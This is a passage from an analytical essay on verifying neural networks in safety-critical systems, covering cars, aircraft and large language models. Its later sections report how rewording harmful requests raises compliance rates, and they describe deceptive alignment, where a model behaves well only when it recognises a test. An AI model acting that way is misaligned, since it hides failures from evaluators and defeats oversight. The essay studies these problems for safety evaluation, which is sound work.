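The labels are also uncertain. Zakrzewski wrote three papers on verifying neural networks between 2001 and 2004, and the review lists one under formal methods, one under control theory and one under probabilistic methods. The probabilistic label is an obvious choice because that paper's title contains the phrase "randomized approach". It isn't clear from the titles of the other two, *Verification of a trained neural network accuracy* and *Verification of performance of a neural network estimator*, why they belong to different families.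 Broderick's two papers, published a year apart, also have different labels despite their nearly identical titles.

The second peak has similar problems, and because it has fewer papers, each one affects the counts more. *Formal Methods for Semi-autonomous Driving* (2015) is not listed under formal methods. Borg and colleagues added a paper on a cruise controller to the starting set to identify approaches based on control theory, but they don't list it under control theory. They added a paper on aircraft collision avoidance to cover probabilistic approaches, then listed it under test-case design. There may be good reasons for each decision. For example, a paper can discuss a method without proposing it as a solution. But if all three papers moved to the more obvious category, the second peak would have four papers on test-case design, three each on probabilistic methods and control theory,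 and two on formal methods. If the solver paper were also moved back to formal methods, formal methods would have three and probabilistic methods two, so no family would stand out either way.

The evidence that probabilistic work declined from the first peak to the second is slightly better than the evidence that it led early on. The two peaks contain 28 papers with a listed solution, 17 in the first and 11 in the second. Eight of the 28 are probabilistic, and two of those eight are in the second peak as printed. If the eight were scattered among the 28 at random, the second peak would contain two or fewer of them 30% of the time, so the printed numbers could easily be chance. With the correction, the second peak has only one, and a result that low would happen 8% of the time. The evidence is weaker than 8% suggests, because the calculation treats the papers as independent and several came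 from the same group.

The rise of test-case design is much less likely to be due to chance, but it might have been much smaller if the review had started from other papers. All five papers on it fall in the second peak, which would happen by chance only about once in 200 times. Three of the five were starting papers, and Borg and colleagues had chosen at least two of them to make sure the review covered test coverage and artificially generated tests. Those three also share an author, Rob Alexander of the University of York. The result still shows that people were working on test design for autonomous systems by 2013.

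The absence of test-case design before 2013 also depends on what the review counted as a paper's solution. NASA's engineers ran many simulated tests, including the F-15 simulator runs with a failed canard. Their papers used these tests to evaluate a monitor or a controller, so the review classified the papers by the method being evaluated. A later paper on how to generate simulated failures would count as test-case design, even though it also relied on simulation.

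Another claim about dates doesn't match the review's table. Borg and colleagues write that state-space explosion, the problem of very large input spaces, has been discussed mainly in recent years, and suggest deep learning may be why. The table lists four papers under this problem, two from 2016 and two from the first peak (2005 and 2007).

The review is therefore a useful overview of what researchers had proposed by 2017. It shows that all three families were in use in the early 2000s and that none was dominant. It is too small to rank them within a period, and it provides only weak evidence that the share of probabilistic methods later fell.

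### What practitioners preferred

Borg and colleagues also surveyed 49 industry practitioners online about the five kinds of solution between 1 July and 31 August 2017. Twenty worked mainly in the car industry and 14 in aerospace, and 38 of the 49 were based mainly in Europe. They rated each solution as not at all (1), slightly (2), somewhat (3), moderately (4) or extremely (5) promising.

| Solution | Median rating | Most common rating | No rating given |
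|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated test cases | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| Formal methods | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Control theory | 4 | 4 | 13 |
| Process guidelines | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| Probabilistic methods | 3 | 3 | 10 |

Simulated test cases received the highest ratings. Of the 41 respondents who rated them, 18 called them extremely promising and 12 moderately promising, which together is almost three quarters. Another eight gave no rating. Probabilistic methods received the lowest ratings and process guidelines the second lowest.

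Borg and colleagues conclude that universities concentrate on the three families while industry would rather see research on simulated tests. The ratings don't fully support the claim about industry. Formal methods and control theory have the same median as simulated tests, "moderately promising", which is the second-highest rating on the scale. Simulated tests are ahead because more people gave them the top rating. Only probabilistic methods have a lower median, which is still "somewhat promising".

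Some of the ratings may also reflect how familiar respondents were with the terms. No respondent claimed to be an expert in machine learning. Sixteen could build a machine learning solution, alone or with guidance, 25 had a basic awareness of machine learning and eight had no knowledge of it. More than a quarter did not rate control theory. "Simulated test cases" is easy to understand without background knowledge, and most engineers in these industries would have seen simulation used. "Probabilistic methods" could refer to many things, from a confidence interval to a Bayesian monitor, and a respondent who had never needed either had little reason to rate probabilistic methods highly.

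The choice between simulation and probabilistic methods is partly artificial, because a probabilistic method is needed to support any claim about the failure rate from a series of passed simulations.

The survey's sample was small and not random. Even if it had been random, 18 top ratings out of 41 would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points in either direction. Borg and colleagues recruited mainly by inviting the extended network of their SMILE project and by advertising in LinkedIn groups, so the people who responded were probably more interested in machine learning and safety than their colleagues. The survey also can't show what American or Chinese engineers preferred, because only seven respondents worked mainly in North America and most of the rest worked in Europe.

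Borg and colleagues present the workshops and the survey as separate sources that both favour simulation, but they invited survey respondents from the same project network that was involved in the last two of the six workshops. Some respondents had probably attended and already discussed these ideas with the researchers, in which case their survey answers partly reflect what the workshops had agreed.

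The dates raise a similar doubt about the project's other main recommendation, the safety cage. Borg and colleagues say that both the workshops and the survey respondents motivated their plan to build one. But Englund, Borg and Duran (2017) write in *SMILE*, the project's own report, that they applied for funding to develop the cage on 13 June 2017, more than two weeks before the survey opened. The survey also didn't include safety cages among the solutions to be rated. Respondents' support came from written comments, such as one from a car-industry architect who expected autonomous driving to stay within "guard rails".

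## How the families' use has shifted since 2015

Four later reviews include more recent work than the 64 papers that Borg and colleagues found. They show that research on verifying learned components grew quickly after 2015, but they provide much less evidence about the balance between the three families because the reviews used different search criteria and categories.

### Four reviews with different rules

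Zhang and Li (2020) looked for ways to check control software that relies on neural networks in *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software*. Tambon and colleagues looked for work that could help certify learned components in transport. *A review on AI Safety in highly automated driving*, by Wäschle, Thaler and colleagues (2022), concentrates on cars. Newcomb and Ochoa's *Formal Methods for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* covers only one family of methods.

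| Review | Period | Papers | Categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Li | January 2011 to November 2018 | 83 | Robustness, failure resilience, test completeness, safety properties, interpretability |
| Tambon and colleagues | January 2015 to September 2020 | 217 | Robustness, uncertainty, explainability, verification, safe reinforcement learning, direct certification |
| Wäschle and colleagues | Mostly 2015 to 2021 | About 135 before the final selection | Established approaches, new approaches |
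| Newcomb and Ochoa | January 2020 to June 2025 | 46 | Eight kinds of formal method |

None of the four classifies papers as probabilistic, formal or control-theoretic, so anyone comparing the families has to reclassify the papers from their descriptions.

The overall growth in the number of papers is fairly certain. Of Zhang and Li's 83 papers, 68 appeared in 2016 or later. Tambon and colleagues found a general rise up to 2019, and their count for 2020 stops in September. Zhang and Li's search method probably did not create this pattern. They found only 27 of their papers through a database search and the other 56 mainly by following references backwards, which tends to turn up older work.

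### What researchers worked on up to 2018

Zhang and Li gave each paper one theme, according to its main contribution. Four papers contained only general ideas, which leaves 79.

| Theme | Papers | Typical work |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 31 | Explaining why a network gave a certain answer |
| Robustness | 17 | Detecting or resisting inputs designed to mislead a network |
| Safety properties | 13 | Proving that a network's outputs stay within limits |
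| Failure resilience | 11 | Tolerating hardware faults |
| Test completeness | 7 | Measuring coverage, generating driving scenes |

Interpretability has by far the most papers, at 31, but most contribute little to verification. Zhang and Li write that explanations of single predictions and pictures of a network's inner layers are "not meaningful for safety assurance". By their classification, 25 of the papers are of these two kinds. The other six try to explain a network's overall logic, for example by training a decision tree to imitate it.

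Nearly all the papers that use formal methods are in the safety-properties theme. Ten of the theme's 13 papers check networks with solvers or calculate sets of possible outputs. Of the other three, one simulates a collision-avoidance system, one searches for failures in a larger system, and one proposes a run-time monitor.

Zhang and Li have no separate theme for probabilistic methods, so someone who read only the theme names could wrongly conclude that probabilistic work had stopped. Their robustness theme includes a paper that uses Bayesian uncertainty to detect misleading inputs, and their failure resilience theme includes one that trains a robot to predict when its own controller will fail.

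### Formal methods from 2020 to mid-2025

Newcomb and Ochoa also placed each study in one category. The table combines their categories with the publication years in their reference list.

| Category | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to June | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability and over-approximation | 1 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 3 | 12 |
| SMT solving | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 11 |
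| Model checking | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Run-time verification | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| Mixed-integer programming | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Shields | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Barrier functions | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Risk verification | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| All | 2 | 8 | 8 | 14 | 6 | 8 | 46 |

Output rose from 6 studies a year in 2020–2022 to about 11 a year afterwards, although Newcomb and Ochoa describe it as steady, with a high in 2023. Reachability studies account for much of the variation. Without them, the counts from 2021 to 2024 are 7, 8, 7 and 6.

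The peak in 2023 may partly reflect the conference *Bridging the Gap between AI and Reality*, which first took place that year and contributed more papers than any other conference.

Most categories are too small to show a trend. Mixed-integer programming went from three studies in 2022 to none after 2023, though leading verifiers still pass some problems to mixed-integer solvers. The SMT category also depends heavily on one verifier, Marabou, which five of its 11 studies use or extend.

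The review can't show how popular formal methods are compared with the other families, because its search selected for papers that use formal-methods terms. A paper had to match at least one formal term, such as "formal verification" or "temporal logic", as well as a term for testing or traditional verification, a term for safety or quality, and a term such as "safety-critical". Newcomb and Ochoa then removed papers that never mentioned "formal verification" or "formal methods". A paper that used conformal prediction to make a car safer would normally have been excluded.

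For papers from the publisher Springer, Newcomb and Ochoa also required a formal term in the title, which cut the results from 705 to 135. Springer was still the largest source in the review, supplying 22 of the 46 studies. Newcomb and Ochoa acknowledge that requiring a term for testing excluded relevant papers too, and they left out work that had not been peer reviewed.

### Methods that changed category

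Barrier functions come from control theory, but two studies that use them now count as formal-methods work. In one, Tan and colleagues (2024) start with a value function, which a network learns during reinforcement learning to predict future reward. They turn it into a barrier function and check whether the result meets the barrier conditions.

The other study, by Zhao and colleagues (2023), appears under mixed-integer programming, although its main result is a barrier function. The method approximates the network with a polynomial, then searches for a barrier function that works for every controller within the approximation error. The search uses sums of squares, because a polynomial that equals a sum of squares is never negative. For example, x² − 2x + 2 equals (x − 1)² + 1², so it is positive for every x. Finding such a sum for each barrier condition proves that the condition holds.

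Tambon and colleagues classify some control-theory work under robustness. They mention four papers that define robustness for systems that change over time, including one by Richards and colleagues (2018) that uses a neural network as a Lyapunov function. They discuss these papers only in supplementary material. A count by main category would not include them as control theory.

Novelty detection has moved even more. Borg and colleagues recommended it as a safety cage for cars, Tambon and colleagues discuss it under uncertainty, and Newcomb and Ochoa include a 2021 monitor by Cheng under run-time verification. The monitor records how selected neurons respond to every training image and builds a set that contains all the responses. If a new image produces a response outside the set, the monitor gives a warning, which guarantees that no training image is close to the new one. The absence of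 a warning guarantees nothing, because the set may also contain responses that no training image produced. The guarantee about warnings makes the method formal, but engineers use it for the same purpose as other novelty detectors. The original version could raise many false alarms.

Statistical methods have also entered the formal category. Five of the 46 studies rely on random samples for at least part of their results:

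- One estimates the worst outcomes of a controller from simulated runs.
- Another lets a trained network choose the actions in a model with random events, then samples runs of the model.
- Two study recurrent networks, which process sequences. One of these samples a simpler model that imitates the network, and the other estimates how often a property holds.
- The last combines a proven shield with statistical estimates of how well the guarded system performs.

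The study of worst outcomes by Cleaveland and colleagues (2022) also addresses the gap between a simulator and the real system. Suppose the simulated braking vehicle's distance from the wall averages at least 50 centimetres in its worst tenth of runs. If the real vehicle's distance never differs from the simulated one by more than 20 centimetres, the corresponding average for the real vehicle is at least 30 centimetres, apart from sampling error. The engineer still has to justify the 20 centimetres with evidence about the real vehicle.

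Counting these five studies as probabilistic and the two on barrier functions as control theory would leave 39 of the 46 as formal. That would be a modest change for this review, but moving seven papers in the 2018 review would have changed the order of the families.

Newcomb and Ochoa define formal verification broadly, as any rigorous mathematical method that reasons logically about a system and gives theoretical guarantees. The definition is defensible, but they don't apply it consistently. When they explain why formal methods are better than traditional ones, they cite studies that criticise traditional methods for giving only statistical guarantees, yet some of the studies they count as formal also give statistical guarantees.

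### Why the counts do not form one curve

Combining the reviews into one series would misleadingly show the share of formal methods falling by about half and then rising to 100%. Formal methods account for 8 of the 34 papers with a listed solution in the 2018 review (24%) and about 10 of the 79 papers that Zhang and Li classified (13%). They account for all 46 papers in Newcomb and Ochoa's review only because that review set out to cover formal methods.

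The review by Tambon and colleagues can't fill the gap in the middle because its categories don't separate proofs from tests. Robustness and verification are its most common topics, but the verification category includes both proofs and tests. Some of the robustness papers also contain proofs, such as a proof that a limited change to the input can change the output only by a limited amount.

The reviews also differ in which kinds of papers they include. Zhang and Li included 25 preprints and six workshop papers because they considered the field immature. Tambon and colleagues excluded workshop papers, while Newcomb and Ochoa accepted them but rejected preprints. New methods often appear in workshops and preprints first, so these choices affect how early a trend appears in a review.

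Reviews count industry involvement differently, so the apparent fall from 57% of papers in Zhang and Li's review to 40% in the one by Tambon and colleagues can mislead. Zhang and Li also counted papers by academics who had tested their method on a real industrial system.

A better comparison would take a fixed set of journals and conferences, draw a random sample of papers from each year, and have several people label every paper under the same definitions. A paper could have more than one label, so one that gives a statistical proof about a barrier function would count for all three families.

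### Whether testing grew faster than proof

Wäschle and colleagues come closest to using a fixed set of sources. They collected 14,996 publications, mostly from selected journals and conferences, and report how many were on each topic in 2015 and 2021.

| Topic | 2015 | 2021 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | 72 | 105 | 1.5 times |
| Verification | 16 | 30 | 1.9 times |
| Validation | 10 | 15 | 1.5 times |
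| Robustness | 6 | 27 | 4.5 times |

Testing was the largest topic in both years, but it grew more slowly than verification and may have become a smaller share of the literature. The largest source in the collection, a computer-vision conference, published about 600 papers in 2015 and more than 1,600 in 2021. Only robustness clearly grew faster than the conference did.

These numbers probably come from keyword matches rather than a careful reading of each paper. The two testing figures add up to 177, more than the roughly 135 relevant publications the reviewers found. In computer vision, "testing" often means measuring accuracy on held-out images rather than designing tests to expose failures. The collection also includes two safety workshops only from 2019 onwards, which may exaggerate the growth in robustness. Wäschle and colleagues saw no clear trend in keyword frequency.

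Coverage-guided testing provides better evidence of growth because its starting date is known. Pei and colleagues introduced neuron coverage in 2017, so most of the 89 papers that Guo and colleagues reviewed in 2025 must have appeared after that. This kind of test-case design therefore grew quickly from almost nothing, but it did not necessarily grow faster than formal verification, which also expanded after Reluplex appeared in 2017.

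### Whether probabilistic methods came back

The 2018 review gave weak evidence that probabilistic methods became less common after the NASA flight-control programme. If they did, the uncertainty category used by Tambon and colleagues could be a sign of their return, since many methods in that category have the same purpose as the F-15 confidence monitor.

Tambon and colleagues distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in the data, such as a sensor error, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having too little data to determine the network's weights. More data of the same kind reduces only the epistemic uncertainty. The F-15 monitor's error bar already included both.

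The monitor's calculation is impractical for a network with millions of weights because it needs a covariance for every pair of weights. Monte Carlo dropout is a common replacement for the part of the calculation that involves the weights. It runs the network several times on the same input, switching off randomly chosen neurons each time. If five runs on one camera image give distances of 2.6, 2.9, 3.0, 3.1 and 3.4 metres, their standard deviation of about 0.3 metres is an estimate of the epistemic uncertainty. The repeated runs increase the computation needed for each image.

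To estimate the noise, engineers can train a network to output both a prediction f(x) and a standard deviation σ(x). Training minimises the average of

(y − f(x))² / (2σ(x)²) + ln σ(x)

where y is the correct answer. A large σ makes the first term smaller and the second larger. For a single example, the sum is lowest when σ equals the size of the error, so the network learns to give a large σ for the kinds of input on which it usually makes large errors.

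Neither number comes with a guarantee. Tambon and colleagues point out that nobody knows the true uncertainty, so testers can't compare the estimates with it. They can check whether the estimates help to catch errors. Suppose a classifier is confident about 800 of 1,000 images and gets 8 of those wrong. The remaining error rate is 0.8% and the remaining accuracy rate is 79.2%, both as shares of all 1,000 images. A stricter confidence threshold would usually lower both, so the engineer has to decide how much accuracy to give up to reduce errors.

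Other new forms do offer guarantees, including randomized smoothing with a tight radius and versions of conformal prediction for changing conditions. These date from 2019 or later, so probabilistic methods have developed since the 2018 review.

It is much less clear that probabilistic methods' share of the research has grown. The five studies with a statistical part in Newcomb and Ochoa's review date from 2021, 2022 (two), 2023 and 2024, and these dates show no trend. The review was also unlikely to find most probabilistic work. The new uncertainty category may partly be a new name for existing work, since Zhang and Li had put similar papers under robustness and failure resilience. There is no good evidence that probabilistic methods ever fell out of use, so it is probably wrong to say that they came back.

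### What certification guidance asks for

Certification also indicates use, because a manufacturer needs evidence that an authority will accept. Until recently, the standards contained little about learned components. Zhang and Li report that IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, highly recommends formal methods for the most critical systems but does not recommend AI. Proving properties of a neural network was therefore not enough to satisfy the standard.

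The table compares the evidence that several documents ask for.

| Document | Applies to | Evidence it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Electronic safety systems | Formal methods highly recommended at high criticality, AI not recommended |
| ISO 26262 | Road vehicles | A safety case, with techniques designed mainly for conventional software |
| ISO/PAS 21448 | Road vehicles | Analysis of hazards that arise without any fault, but no strict criteria for uncertainty or robustness |
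| UL 4600 | Driverless vehicles | A safety case made up of claims and supporting evidence |
| Overarching Properties | Aircraft | Arguments about intent, correctness and acceptability |
| EASA's 2025 proposal | AI in aviation | Technology-independent requirements for AI assurance, human factors and ethics |

The US Federal Aviation Administration introduced the Overarching Properties as an alternative to its usual software standard. For the braking controller, the property of intent would mean that f(x) ≤ 2x is the right rule, correctness that the controller obeys it in the expected conditions, and acceptability that nothing else in the software creates an unacceptable danger. Tambon and colleagues note that the approach is hard to enforce without a clear list of criteria, and that it did not seem to be widely used when they wrote.

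Zhang and Li compared the research with the properties that developers are expected to demonstrate under IEC 61508. None of the 83 papers they reviewed addressed defence against common-cause failure, such as a sensor fault that affects both a network and its guard. None dealt with precisely defined test configurations, and only three with whether tests could be repeated. These are ordinary engineering requirements, and none of the three families meets them automatically.

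Direct work on certification was also rare. Only 14 of the 217 papers that Tambon and colleagues reviewed proposed a way to certify a complete system with a learned component. Most of the others addressed one technical problem, such as robustness, without showing how the result would satisfy a standard.

Aviation has since moved closer to specific rules. In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) opened a three-month consultation on its first regulatory proposal for AI. EASA presents the proposal as a response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the proposal prepares the industry for AI that assists people and AI that works with them. EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the general framework to each area of aviation.

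Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* describes the proposed requirements as technology-independent. EASA's earlier guidance also set objectives and let developers choose the tools. This approach avoids writing into law a method that may soon be out of date. However, it also means we can't tell from the rules which family of methods is prevailing, and a developer can't be sure in advance that a particular proof or statistical bound will be enough.

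EASA's technical studies give a better idea of the evidence it has considered. It worked with Daedalean, a company that develops camera systems for aircraft, on a network that detects other aircraft. The table of contents of their second report lists uncertainty estimation, unfamiliar inputs, run-time monitoring, and the combination of the network with conventional tracking, which follows an object from one image to the next.

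EASA also studied formal methods with Collins Aerospace, in a 2023 report on a network that estimates how much longer an aircraft part will last. Newcomb and Ochoa describe a study in which Collins researchers analyze such a network. Whenever the calculated bounds are too loose to prove a property, the researchers run random simulations to look for a violation.

International standards have started to cover formal methods for neural networks. In 2020, a survey of AI standards cited by Wäschle and colleagues concluded that the science of verifying neural networks was not yet solid enough to standardise. Three years later, ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 24029-2, which explains how to select and apply formal methods to prove that a network is robust. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles over a system's whole life. It calls for an argument supported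 by evidence, so a developer can combine proofs, tests and statistical results.

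## Applying the three families to large language models

The certification guidance described so far mostly concerns components with narrow tasks, such as detecting a sign or steering an aircraft. A large language model is a network that continues text by calculating a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), picking one, adding it to the text and repeating. Researchers have adapted methods from all three families to large language models, but the models lack several things that made the braking controller easy to analyse.

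### What changes when inputs and outputs are text

A verifier can prove that a model gives the same answer for every image within a small distance of a photograph, as it should, because those images look alike. Text has no natural distance of this kind, since adding the single token "not" reverses a sentence's meaning and a paraphrase can keep the meaning while changing every word.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how much rewording a harmful request changes a model's likelihood of complying. They had a language model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests, then estimated how likely several other models were to comply. Phi-4's estimated probability of complying with a request for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes was about one in a million, but it was 19% for the worst rewording.

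Splitting the input range into pieces, which works for an aircraft network with five inputs, is also infeasible for a large language model, because a vocabulary of 48,000 tokens allows about 10¹⁵⁹ possible prompts of 34 tokens.

The outputs are just as open-ended. The condition x ≥ 0 defines safety for the braking vehicle, but no agreed rule separates harmful responses from harmless ones. Researchers often use another language model, called a judge, to classify responses. For harmful requests, Angell and colleagues used a judge that scores each response from 0 to 1, and they counted scores of 0.75 or more as harmful. Their results are therefore probabilities of a high score, and they measure harm only as accurately as the judge does.

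Deployed models also answer far more prompts than any test set contains. By the 3/n rule, a million test prompts without a harmful response rule out failure rates above three in a million. A service that answers a billion similar prompts a day could still produce 3,000 harmful responses daily.

### Estimating the probability of a rare output

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied how often a random prompt would lead to a particular token. They used three transformers (the network design behind most language models) with one, two and four layers, each set to always pick its most probable next token. They chose this problem because it was small enough to check by brute force.

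They defined eight kinds of random prompt, such as strings of Spanish or Python tokens, and ran 4.3 billion prompts for each kind and model to find the true probabilities. They then selected tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method could use at most 65,536 runs, too few for plain sampling to be useful.

Two of the methods use importance sampling and search for prompts that favour the target token. A third, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), doesn't need to find such a prompt. For 65,536 prompts, it records the activations, which are the internal numbers from which the network calculates its next token. It splits each set of activations into two uncorrelated parts, then combines every first part with every second part, which gives 4.3 billion artificial cases.

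Suppose the target token appears only if both parts are unusual, and each is unusual in one prompt in 10,000. The sample contains six or seven examples of each but probably none where both occur together. If the parts are independent, QLD can still calculate that the combination occurs about once in 100 million prompts. But uncorrelated parts can still be dependent, and the estimate can then be badly wrong.

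Importance sampling did better than QLD in this comparison. But Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates using a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a tester would not normally know. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared the unadjusted estimates. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while QLD's estimates tended to be too high.

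Parulekar and Liu's own method applies the idea behind subset simulation to the activations. It measures closeness to the target by the gap between the target token's score and the highest score of any other token, and it moves towards the target in stages. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, it did better than QLD on the one-layer and four-layer models and about as well on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, QLD could do better because it tends to overestimate. The second comparison is probably more relevant to catastrophic failures.

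These results are still far from supporting a safety claim. The largest model had four layers, the tokens in each prompt were independent, and a developer worried about a single token could block it. Methods that work on activations can also count combinations of activations that no real text would produce. Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not certified bounds.

Angell and colleagues studied larger models and complete responses. They kept the prompt fixed and let the response vary by having the model pick tokens at random. The table shows the share of 313 harmful requests that produced at least one harmful response. For the single attempt, the model always picked the most probable token instead.

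| Model | One attempt | 10,000 random attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Small errors by the judge could inflate the last column. If it wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, then 63% of requests would appear to produce harm even if none did. The large differences between models suggest that such errors don't explain all of the apparent harm, but the exact percentages may be too high.

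Angell and colleagues avoided taking 10,000 samples per request by sampling from an altered copy of the model. They added a fixed vector to its activations to make harmful responses more likely, then corrected for this change with importance-sampling weights. Their estimates matched those from brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000.

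Brute-force sampling with 10,000 responses can't confirm estimates far below one in 10,000, such as the one-in-a-million figure for Phi-4. The high estimates for rewordings are more trustworthy, because ordinary sampling from the worst rewordings produced harmful responses sooner. The method also needs access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't apply it to a closed model.

### Forecasting from test scale to deployment scale

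A developer may also want to know how bad the worst prompt in deployment will be. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast this with extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For each test prompt, they find the probability p that the model produces the harmful behaviour and convert it to a score:

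ψ = −ln(−ln p)

They take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to the logarithm of the share of prompts, S, that score above ψ:

ln S = aψ + b

Setting S = 1/n gives the forecast for the worst of n prompts, ψ = −(ln n + b)/a.

The line means that each tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks the exponent of p by the same factor. If the worst of 100 prompts has p = 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 has p = 10⁻⁴, the exponent has shrunk by a third. If this trend continues, p will be 0.2% for the worst of 10,000 prompts, 1.7% for the worst of 100,000, and 6.5% for the worst of a million. Evaluators can therefore use a test in which every response was harmless to forecast a prompt that draws a harmful response about one time in 15.

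Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 requests for instructions on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts using samples of 100 to 1,000 requests and compared them with the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. In most of these tests, p was the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little computation to calculate.

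The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A simpler method, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Underestimates, which give false reassurance, made up 34% of the forecasts, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

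The method assumes that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution and that the linear trend continues beyond the test data. Jones and colleagues tested it on deployments at most a thousand times larger than the test set, but a real deployment could be a million times larger.

Later evidence is less encouraging. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic, with p as the probability that the response begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen because the error was large, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

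This can happen, for example, when deployment contains a rare kind of prompt that the test set lacks. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is in a language for which safety training failed, and the model complies with half of those prompts. A test set of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing none of them, in which case the line describes only the other prompts. A deployment of a million prompts would contain about 100 of them.

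Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model to make the forecast accurate. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large simulated deployment, then train the model to reduce the forecast error. In a game where the model must keep a password secret, this cut the squared error by a factor of about 60. The approach is promising for known kinds of rare prompt, but it is harder to see why it would work for kinds that were also missing from training.

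Angell and colleagues also reported accurate forecasts of the worst case, using their own probability estimates. Their test was easier because they randomly split rewordings of the same 309 requests into 30% for testing and 70% for deployment. The deployment set was therefore little more than twice the size of the test set, and most of its requests also appeared in the test set in other wordings.

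### When a model recognises a test

All of these calculations assume that a model behaves the same in testing as in deployment. A braking controller has no input that reveals whether engineers are testing it, but a language model's prompt can contain many clues that it is being tested. Wu and Hilton describe a particularly difficult case called deceptive alignment, in which a model checks for signs that it is in training and behaves well only when it finds them.

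Suppose a model responds harmfully to a share p of prompts in deployment. If it recognises a share r of test prompts and always behaves well on those, the measured failure rate is

(1 − r)·p

With p = 1/1,000 and r = 99%, the tester measures a failure rate of 1 in 100,000. Running more tests only makes this wrong estimate more precise. If r is 100%, the tester sees no failures, however many tests they run. Extreme-value forecasts have the same problem, because their scores come from the same tests. The error is the same whether the model is hiding its failures or just responds more carefully to prompts that resemble exam questions.

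Correcting the result requires knowing r, which is hard to measure. A tester can count how often a model writes that it is probably in a test, but the model may recognise other tests without writing so. Comparing test results with logs from real use measures the effect more directly, but only for failures common enough to appear in the logs.

Using real prompts can also make it harder for a model to recognize that it is being tested. Jones and colleagues suggest building test sets from past use or a small trial release, mainly so that the prompts are representative. Real prompts help less when a model acts on its own, because a test with a simulated bank or computer network may contain unrealistic details.

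Wu and Hilton suggest rare-output estimation. The tester would define a distribution of prompts broad enough to give every possible deployment prompt at least a tiny probability, then estimate the chance of a catastrophic response. A method like QLD could in principle detect the danger without anyone finding the prompt that triggers it. This would require a definition of catastrophe so strict that the model could never meet it by accident, and much better estimators than those available for four-layer models.

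### Guaranteed safe AI

A proof that covers every possible input does not depend on sampling, so a model gains nothing by recognising a test. This is one of the best arguments for guaranteed safe AI, an approach that *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) defines in terms of three parts:

- A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
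- A verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification, according to the world model.

The guard on the braking controller is a small example. Its world model contains the rule for the next distance and the 1-metre limit on the sensor error, and its specification is x ≥ 0. The proof uses no property of the network, so it would still hold if a large language model chose the speed. An untrusted AI system could also write the proof, because a small program can check it.

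The most serious objection is that this program can't check whether the world model is true. Yu (2026) warns in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of learned world models, that accurate predictions alone do not establish safety, because errors in observations, memory or dynamics can lead to unsafe decisions. The risk grows when a system searches for good plans. If errors in a world model let one dangerous plan in 1,000 pass, a search through 10,000 dangerous plans will find about ten that pass.

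For text, the world model would also have to include people. To prove that no answer from a chemistry assistant contributes to a poisoning, the engineer would have to model what readers do with the answers. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* recommends conservative models, which include more possible effects than will occur. But if the model assumed that any reader might misuse any fact, almost no answers could be proven safe, and a proof based on more optimistic assumptions about readers would guarantee little.

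One good reply from supporters is that the world model needn't be complete. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* states that the necessary detail depends on the specification and on how the system will be used. A system that controls a chemical plant can have a useful guarantee about pressure and temperature even if the world model leaves out human behaviour. This reply works for narrow tasks, but it leaves a general assistant without guarantees.

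The other reply is to measure the world model's error. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that AI agents learn world models that a verifier can analyse, and that the agents detect and correct deviations from the specification as they operate. It cites research in which the simplified model's error can be measured. An engineer could then add that error to the safety margin. But a measurement from data is reliable only for conditions like those in the data, so the proof again depends on a statistical claim.

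The definition also allows a probability distribution over several world models, which makes doubt about the world model explicit. Suppose the engineer is 90% sure of a world model in which the proof limits the chance of harm to 1%, and has no proof for the alternatives. The overall bound is then 10.9%, of which 10 percentage points come from the alternatives.

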